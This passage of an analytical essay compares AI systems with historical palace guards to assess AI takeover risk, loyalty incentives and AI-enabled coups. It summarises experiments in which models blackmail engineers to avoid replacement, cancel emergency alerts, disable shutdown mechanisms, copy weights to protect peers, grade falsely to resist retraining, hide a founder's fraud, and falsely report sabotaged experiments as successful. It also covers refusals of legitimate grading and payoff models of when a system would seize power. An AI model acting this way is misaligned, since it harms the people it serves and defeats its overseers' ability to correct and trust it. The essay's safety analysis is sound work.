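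Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within twenty years below 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen. Six years before the debate, he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear on pavements everywhere. They worked well and the company has grown, but they are still not everywhere. Lee thinks humanoid robots will take even longer. Their hands are much less sensitive than human ones, and a prototype may need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Once a good prototype exists, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce enough cheap and reliable robots.

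He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest by experiment. She suspects that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware. She also thinks AI systems might not need humanoid robots if they invent tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do.

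Lee's evidence is strongest on cost and repair, problems that better software alone will not solve. Lee offers less evidence on how fast systems much more intelligent than today's could redesign the hardware. Lee and Cotra agree on what to watch over the next few years, including how many humanoid robots companies build and how good they become. Cotra would also look for more automation inside factories and power stations, while Lee expects simpler robots to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and leave the rest to people.

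### Taking over before becoming self-sufficient

In other accounts, too, the dependence would shrink gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a possible industrial base that makes its own robots, factories, power plants and chips, and whose growth isn't limited by human labour. People would still have to help build the first capable robots, so growth would begin fairly slowly. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to machine industry in space, which would need Earth's factories and energy for most of its early growth.

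An AI system could leave by moving into space, as Alp Tegin left for Ghazna. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) similarly argues that a system able to supply its own energy would not need to seize power from anyone. This fits the earlier finding that closing a guard's exit can turn a departure into a coup. But the idea is speculative, and a system that needed nothing from people would also lose nothing by harming them. Moving into space would take decades at least, so this exit would not be open in the years when makers relied most on the system's physical dependence on them.

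A system also doesn't have to be self-sufficient to take over. Cotra thinks AI systems could control the world while people still did important physical work. She and Lee discuss a society in which an AI system makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee hopes nobody would put up with this, but thinks it would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace the workers.

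Cotra and Lee disagree about how many workers such a society would need. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions because the work is so scattered. A mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody at that mine. The number affects how a takeover could happen, because, as Cotra points out, once the systems needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough for one.

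The Mamluks ruled Egypt for 267 years while depending on its peasants to grow food and pay taxes. *al-Mamluk Takeover* calls their coup "a civilizational upgrade", since Cairo grew rich and the Mongols lost at Ayn Jalut. Even if that is fair, the Mamluks had a practical reason to keep Egypt prosperous, and a self-sufficient AI population would not have that reason to keep people alive. Physical dependence therefore protects humanity from extinction much better than from losing control.

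### The same terms for a stronger system

An AI system that physically depends on people to run has less to gain by overthrowing them. The ties that sultans created lacked this advantage, since cutting a guard off from his family mostly made it harder for him to leave.

McMahon and Slantchev's model of the ruler and his general can show how much this helps, if an AI system weighs its options as the general does. Suppose again that serving is worth 0.4, a takeover takes 0.1 off the payoff, and there is no outside enemy. A takeover is now worth the chance of winning multiplied by the chance that the system could stay in operation after it won, minus 0.1. The table gives the highest chance of staying in operation at which the system still prefers to serve.

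| System's strength | Chance of winning | Limit if serving is worth 0.4 | Limit if serving is worth 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | No limit | No limit |
| 3 | 75% | 67% | No limit |
| 6 | 86% | 58% | 88% |
| Far above 6 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 75% |

Without physical dependence, no benefit below 0.9 could keep every general loyal, however strong he became. With physical dependence, even an extremely strong system keeps serving for a benefit of 0.4 if its chance of surviving alone is below 50%. No sultan could make his guards dependent in this way, because mamluks who seized the palace could still feed themselves.

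But the limit falls as the system grows stronger, because a stronger system would be better at defeating its makers. Its chance of staying in operation is likely to rise, because it would also be better at running factories. If it could make people work for it, that chance might already be high while it still needed millions of them. A fixed supply of chips or tokens that satisfied one version of a system might therefore not satisfy a later one.

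Makers could offer each new version more, or limit what it controls, as a ruler might give an able general fewer troops. Limiting control costs makers money, since customers pay for systems that can act for them.

### Makers who need their systems

AI companies are also becoming more dependent on their systems. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that they are already trying to automate as much of their own research and development as they can. She told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI more in their safety work as it improves. A company that does this will need its AI systems in order to keep them under control.

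A company can use its AI systems heavily without needing them much. For example, its programmers may let an AI agent write code that they could have written themselves a little more slowly.

Cotra proposes a better test, asking what would happen if either the people or the machines disappeared. Farm machinery has multiplied harvests, but without people it would grow nothing. She calls a sector's machines adequate when they could make some progress on their own. They reach parity when losing them would slow the work more than losing all the people, and supremacy when people only get in the way, as they now do in chess.

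By this standard, she thinks AI systems are not yet adequate at AI research. She expects that the agents would get hopelessly stuck within weeks if people stopped doing it, though she would not be very surprised to learn that they were already adequate. She expects adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps two years later. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent in an earlier estimate.

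Parity matters most for the makers' safety. A company that has passed it could still switch its systems off, but would lose more than half its speed and might fall behind its competitors. The systems' customers could face the same problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that an organisation can have the legal right and the physical means to stop a system but still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. It recommends independent backup systems, staff who keep their skills and rehearsed plans for changing over.

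Rulers faced the same difficulty, since they could safely remove a guard only when they had other troops ready. An untested backup is more like Selim III's New Order troops, which he disbanded when he needed them, than Mahmud II's gunners. Backups also cost money, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to delay them.

Makers' dependence on their AI systems becomes more serious when the systems help to produce their own successors. After 1260 the Mamluk sultans, who were former slaves, decided which boys to buy, how to train them and whom to promote. AI agents already do part of the work of building later AI systems, but the makers' staff still decide what to build and whether to release it. That difference would shrink if the staff approved work they could no longer check. They would still make the final decision, but they would rely on the systems' description of what they were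 approving.

The Mamluks controlled their own recruitment but were still divided, because each intake was loyal to the master who had bought it. Humphreys calls the resulting politics "a truly Hobbesian world". An AI system that trained its successor might also produce one that did not share its aims.

The Mamluks never fully controlled their supply of recruits, because merchants had to keep bringing boys from lands the sultans did not rule. AI systems could reach a similar position. Cotra expects them to take over AI research before they can run the mines, factories and power stations it depends on, so for some years they could be training their own successors while still relying on people for every new chip.

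## How an AI system differs from a human guard

An AI system that trained its own successors would have an opportunity much like the one the Bahriyya had in 1250, but it might not want to use it. Guards already wanted wealth, safety and rank when they were recruited, which gave them reasons to want power. Training didn't remove those wants, so a ruler could only try to satisfy them. Didius Julianus could bid for the throne in sesterces because he knew the guardsmen wanted money.

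An AI system has no body to feed, no old age to save for and no family. Its aims come from its training, so it may never come to want money or rank. But it learned from text written by people who want such things, and that text includes many stories about machines that fight their makers.

Some philosophers and computer scientists also expect a system to seek power whatever its aims are. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) summarises this argument, known as instrumental convergence. A system cannot work towards any goal once it is switched off, and resources help with most goals. Almost any goal therefore gives a system a reason to protect itself and gather resources, so it could resist replacement without anything like a guard's fear of prison or poverty.

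The maker of an AI system can test its behaviour in ways a ruler could not test a guard's. A sultan could not find out whether his regiment would kill his son, because the killing would happen only after the sultan's death. A maker can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times before release, read what it writes as it works, and train it again if it behaves badly. These checks are imperfect, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and the reasoning it writes down may not be what produced its actions.

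### Copies, replacements and successors

The maker of an AI system can train it once and then copy it, whereas a sultan who wanted another thousand mamluks had to buy another thousand boys and wait years while they trained. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute on AI strategy, estimates that companies could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030, assuming that each copy uses computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

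Copies of one model with the same information would probably make the same choices, so a plot among them might take far less persuasion than one among human guards. Copying also helps the maker, because a dangerous tendency found in one copy is almost certainly present in all of them, whereas an emperor who tested one Praetorian's loyalty learned little about the others.

An AI model is also easier to replace than a guard was. Its maker can finish and test a new model before withdrawing the old one, and can bring the old one back if the new one fails. Makers replace models routinely, so models normally face the threat of replacement that turned Turanshah's officers against him. If models minded being replaced, they would always have a motive to resist.

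An AI company can make a model's retirement less final than the death in prison that Turanshah's officers expected. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Anthropic tells its Claude models that it will try to preserve the weights of models it no longer sells, even if the company closes. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a stored model could be run again.

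An AI system also has no sons to place in the corps or on the throne. Its closest equivalent to an heir is the next model, which it may help train. Experiments can test whether a system would try to influence that training.

### Fear of replacement

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 4 would resist being replaced. The model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers encouraged it to think about the long-term consequences of its responses and left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. In most runs it threatened to expose the affair.

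Other companies' models behaved similarly. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent. The lowest rate Fortune reports is 79 per cent, for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a more extreme version in which an executive was trapped in a server room running out of oxygen and the models could cancel the emergency alert. On average, they did so about 60 per cent of the time.

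The situation was highly artificial. Real companies rarely leave news of a replacement and evidence of an affair where the same model will find both, and a real assistant could usually object, ask somebody else or offer a compromise. The emirs who killed Turanshah also had other options. Some could have fled to Syria, as many of the Bahriyya did four years later.

Small changes in wording also had large effects on some models. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* repeated the test on five much smaller models, with and without three extra lines of instructions that included the statement "all strategies are acceptable". The extra lines raised one model's blackmail rate from 18 to 68 per cent and another's from 28 to 61, while the other three stayed at or near zero. Kahn reports that in March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind saw self-protective scheming fall to almost nothing when they removed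 language stressing the importance of the model's goal. Such language almost never appears in the instructions that businesses use.

Newer models do better on the original test. *From 8B to Frontier*, the sequel to the study of small models, tested 22 models from nine developers on blackmail, espionage and the lethal scenario. The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models misbehaved in 0 to 1 per cent of runs, even when told in their instructions that nobody would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 still let the executive die in every run.

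### How far makers can change a model's aims

The improvement in Anthropic's models came from changes in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the blackmail mainly to a gap in the training of the Claude 4 models. Most of the examples that taught them to behave well were ordinary conversations, in which the model did not use tools or act on its own. The researchers think a model took the test for the start of a dramatic story and did what AI characters in such stories often do. Models misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They behaved better after further training on invented stories about admirable AI systems, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

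Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations very like those in the tests, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Another dataset, in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma, worked about as well with one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of temptation examples.

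No ruler had this kind of control. Al-Salih could not find the fault in the Bahriyya's upbringing, correct it and try the same men again. But a maker that trains an AI system on scenarios like those in its own test may stop the system from failing the test without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary of the same work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has attempted blackmail in this test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

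Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid dramatic stories by giving ten models routine office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a short budget or finishing an analysis before a computer shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits without approval or tampering with the shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), including some in which the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

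The team then changed one feature of the tasks at a time.

| Change to the task | Effect on how often models took the shortcut, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The official procedure no longer worked | +15.7 |
| The rules permitted the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules on the shortcut were vague | +4.8 |
| The instructions called success critical | 0.0 |
| The instructions added existential stakes to critical ones | −0.5 |
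| A permitted shortcut no longer helped with the task | −7.6 |

Models broke the rules mainly when they could not finish the job otherwise, and raising the stakes made no real difference. In 74 of the 83 cases that the records clearly supported, the model tried the official procedure first. This resembles a clerk who bends the rules to meet a deadline more than a guard who fears for his post. When the team repeated the blocked tasks with the Gemini models, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Either reminding them of the policy or giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck cut this to four. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, but their tasks were short and had no lasting consequences, so the results are weak evidence of what a system would do if it could gain much more.

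### Servants who protect one another

The Bahriyya killed Turanshah together, as comrades who all stood to lose their posts. In 2026 researchers began to test whether AI models would protect one another in a similar way. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as grading another AI agent's work or clearing files from a server. An honest grade would get the other agent shut down, and following the rules for clearing files would delete its weights. The model learned about its past dealings with the agent from company documents or its own notes, and nobody asked it to protect the agent.

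All eight models protected other agents at least sometimes. They raised those agents' grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied the weights to another server, or behaved properly only when they thought people were watching. Kahn reports that in 99.7 per cent of trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an agent with which it had worked well. Gemini 3 Pro once changed the date on a file of weights so that the file would qualify for transfer. It also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when another agent was present, and in 1 per cent when it was alone.

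Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused to do the work, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that she did not know why it differed from the other models.

The researchers suggest that the cause may be a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). These explanations predict different behaviour towards people. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, tested this by replacing the AI agent with a human employee who would lose his job. The four models in this part of the study protected the human about as much as the AI, so their behaviour does not look like khushdashiyya, which favoured comrades over outsiders.

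The replication confirmed that models protected cooperative agents more, but the size of the effect was less certain. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team had also rerun Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings and got different results, possibly because Google had changed the model. The replicators also tested a small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its training. Its overall misbehaviour rate stayed at around 16 per cent, but it copied weights less often and pretended to comply more often.

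Even general kindness in AI systems would be a problem for a developer that uses them to check other AI systems. A second force protected a ruler only if it was willing to act against the first, and a model that inflates another model's grades is a poor check on it. The danger also extends beyond laboratory tests. In August 2026 METR reported that OpenAI agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

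Another set of experiments is more relevant to the question of heirs. Companies use models as judges, and the judges' labels can decide what later models learn. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, showed Claude models records in which another Claude model had refused an instruction on moral grounds, such as an instruction to help maintain a system for spying on citizens. The judge had to say whether the other model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

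When the researchers told Claude Mythos Preview, acting as the judge, that the correct answer would help train certain refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong answer in 85.6 per cent of cases. When they told it that the wrong answer would have this effect, the figure fell to 16.7 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent. Judges from other companies were wrong in 1 to 14 per cent of cases when told that the correct answer would remove the refusals. But the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to favour, so the gap does not show that the other models are more trustworthy.

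A stricter definition of following an instruction cut Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6 to 6.7 per cent, partly because the model often declined to answer. Even when the judges could formally abstain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong answer in 26.7 per cent of cases. These judges seem to have been protecting a value, the willingness to refuse, and some described the training as changing future versions of themselves. A mamluk officer wanted a post for his son whatever the son believed, whereas the judges seem to have been protecting certain beliefs in later models, even if those models had nothing else in common with them.

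### What these tests cannot show about motives

None of these experiments shows why a model acted as it did. Potter's team lists several possible causes of peer protection: playing a role, copying patterns from training text, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve others. Kahn adds that Anthropic's promise to preserve old weights might have given Claude the idea that preventing deletion matters. The models' written reasoning does not settle the question, because a justification might be the cause of the action or an excuse written to fit it. The replicators found, for example, that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, almost always noted that protecting the other agent conflicted with its instructions, and then justified doing it anyway.

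Models may also have guessed that they were being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned this possibility in 12 of 20 runs of one scenario from Lynch and colleagues. Lynch and colleagues had searched for situations in which models fail, so their figures show that a behaviour can occur, not how often it would occur in normal use.

Whether a model is playing a part or wants to survive matters for predicting what a stronger system would do. A model that is playing a part might stop when its instructions change, but one that wants to survive might hide the wish until it can act on it safely. A few lines of instructions have a strong effect, which suggests that many of today's models do not have a fixed desire to survive, whereas a mamluk commander wanted to keep his iqta whatever his orders were. But the evidence about models comes from systems that had little to gain by rebelling, and the Praetorians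 also served peacefully for most of their history.

### When the servant always obeys

Rulers would have welcomed a guard like an AI system built to always obey one person, but their subjects would have lost the protection of guards who could refuse an order. That protection was weak but real, since Al-Salih had to search among his mamluks for men willing to kill his captive brother. Hume remarked that a ruler must lead his armed men by their opinion, which puts the ruler in danger but also limits what he can do.

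Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence. AI systems that could do all of these jobs might obey a single person. A coup leader could then replace even his own supporters, and strikes or civil disobedience might achieve little.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why coups have needed other people's cooperation. He draws on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that plotters succeed by persuading soldiers that everyone else already supports them. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have won. A minority can succeed if people in the majority don't realise that most others agree with them, as Otho did with a few dozen men in AD 69. But soldiers in the United States strongly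 oppose breaking the law and expect their comrades to oppose it too, so a president who wanted to overthrow the constitution could expect little help from them. Davidson worries that robots could replace these soldiers and that programming the robots to obey the president might be legal.

Forethought also warns that the head of an AI company who had replaced most of his staff with obedient systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass this loyalty to the next, until it reached systems that the army used. In this respect AI would serve its maker better than any mamluk could, because he could train the same loyalty into every later model or transfer it to his heir.

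Forethought acknowledges that AI systems will not be blindly loyal by default, because the public and officials will press for systems that obey the law. It thinks leaders might obtain loyal systems anyway. In one of its imagined cases, an army in a hurry buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. Complete obedience also seems some way off technically, since several models in the 2026 experiments refused or interfered when they disapproved of their work. But a company that wanted more obedience would presumably train for it, and Anthropic's success against blackmail suggests that training can change behaviour a great deal.

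Forethought recommends that companies forbid their systems to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties, share advanced capabilities with several independent groups, and adopt security measures that constrain their own senior executives. It wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure nobody directs enough of it to stage a coup. Nizam al-Mulk recommended an army of several peoples for much the same reason, but he wanted to protect the ruler from his soldiers, while Forethought wants to protect the public from the ruler. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but thinks leaders may not try unless they see a clear opportunity.

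### Which takeover is worse

A critic can object that this focuses on the lesser danger. Suppose rule by one person would destroy a tenth as much of the future's value as rule by AI systems with aims of their own. If a human coup ended the race between AI developers, and that race would otherwise have led to an AI takeover with a probability above 10 per cent, the coup would be better on average. On these assumptions, preventing human coups could do harm.

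The argument depends on the coup preventing an AI takeover, which is doubtful. A coup leader who replaced people with AI systems would have few people left to check those systems. Forethought notes that such a leader might unknowingly rely on systems with hidden aims, and that these systems could help him take power and then take it from him. Several of the recommended safeguards also work against both dangers. For example, an audit that could detect secret loyalty to a chief executive might also detect a system's own hidden aims. Someone who fears an AI takeover more than a coup therefore still has reason to support most of Forethought's remedies, though perhaps not those that spread powerful systems among more groups.

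### Whom the system should obey

Anthropic is one of two leading AI makers that have published rules on this question. In January 2026 it issued a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to think and behave. Anthropic lists helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power among the few things Claude must never do, and it tells Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs even if Anthropic asks. Its reasoning, which is close to Forethought's, is that power grabs have usually needed the help of many people. AI might make those people unnecessary, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse in their place. It compares Claude to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters.

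OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. Lynch and colleagues quote a rule that the model should refuse to help with illegal activity and another that forbids it to act "as an enforcer of laws or morality". They write that Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini.

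Both companies therefore want a system that refuses to do wrong but does not act alone to prevent it. Anthropic allows Claude to object and to stop working, but tells it not to deceive the people it works for, sabotage their work or resist shutdown and retraining, even if it concludes that Anthropic is behaving badly. Under such a rule, a Praetorian could refuse the emperor's order to kill a senator but could not kill the emperor to prevent the murder.

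Models do not always keep to this line. Lynch and colleagues placed GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional company founder who was hiding a payment to himself from his investors. In 13 of 20 runs it altered records to hide evidence against him. In another run it warned the investors by email, although he had told it to stop. In a second scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was working on an experiment that it considered harmful to AI models, and it secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had worked. Most other models that interfered in this scenario told the research team what they had done.

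Refusing is not always neutral. Didius Julianus fell partly because his guard would not fight for him. If many copies of one model did most of a government's work, they might all refuse at once, and one mistaken judgement could stop the whole state. People judge separately, so they need not all make the same mistake.

A rule of passive refusal also leaves a gap that Davidson describes. He thinks a plotter might need only about a tenth of an automated army to be secretly loyal to him, as long as the rest did nothing during the crisis. Systems that refused both to join the coup and to act on their own judgement would do nothing unless somebody with authority ordered them to defend the government. Allowing them to defend it on their own initiative would close the gap, but it would also bring back a guard that decides who rules.

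The hardest problem is that an AI system able to refuse a tyrant can also refuse a legitimate overseer, so it has to tell them apart. The Claude judges in Lynch and colleagues' experiment got this wrong, at least by Anthropic's rules. One reasoned that a truthful answer would serve "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself", although the instructions presented the pipeline as Anthropic's own. Claude Haiku 4.5 likewise refused to grade another agent honestly because the result would be a shutdown, which the company in the scenario had the right to order.

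Anthropic's solution is to let Claude refuse tasks but not its own correction. People can then retrain a model that refuses the wrong things, but whoever controls the training can also remove justified refusals. Claude's refusal could stop an official who asks for help with a coup, but not a chief executive who can secretly retrain the model. Forethought's measures against senior executives are meant to address this weakness, and they depend on employees, auditors and officials who would notice and object. A company that replaced most of its employees with AI systems would have fewer people to do this.
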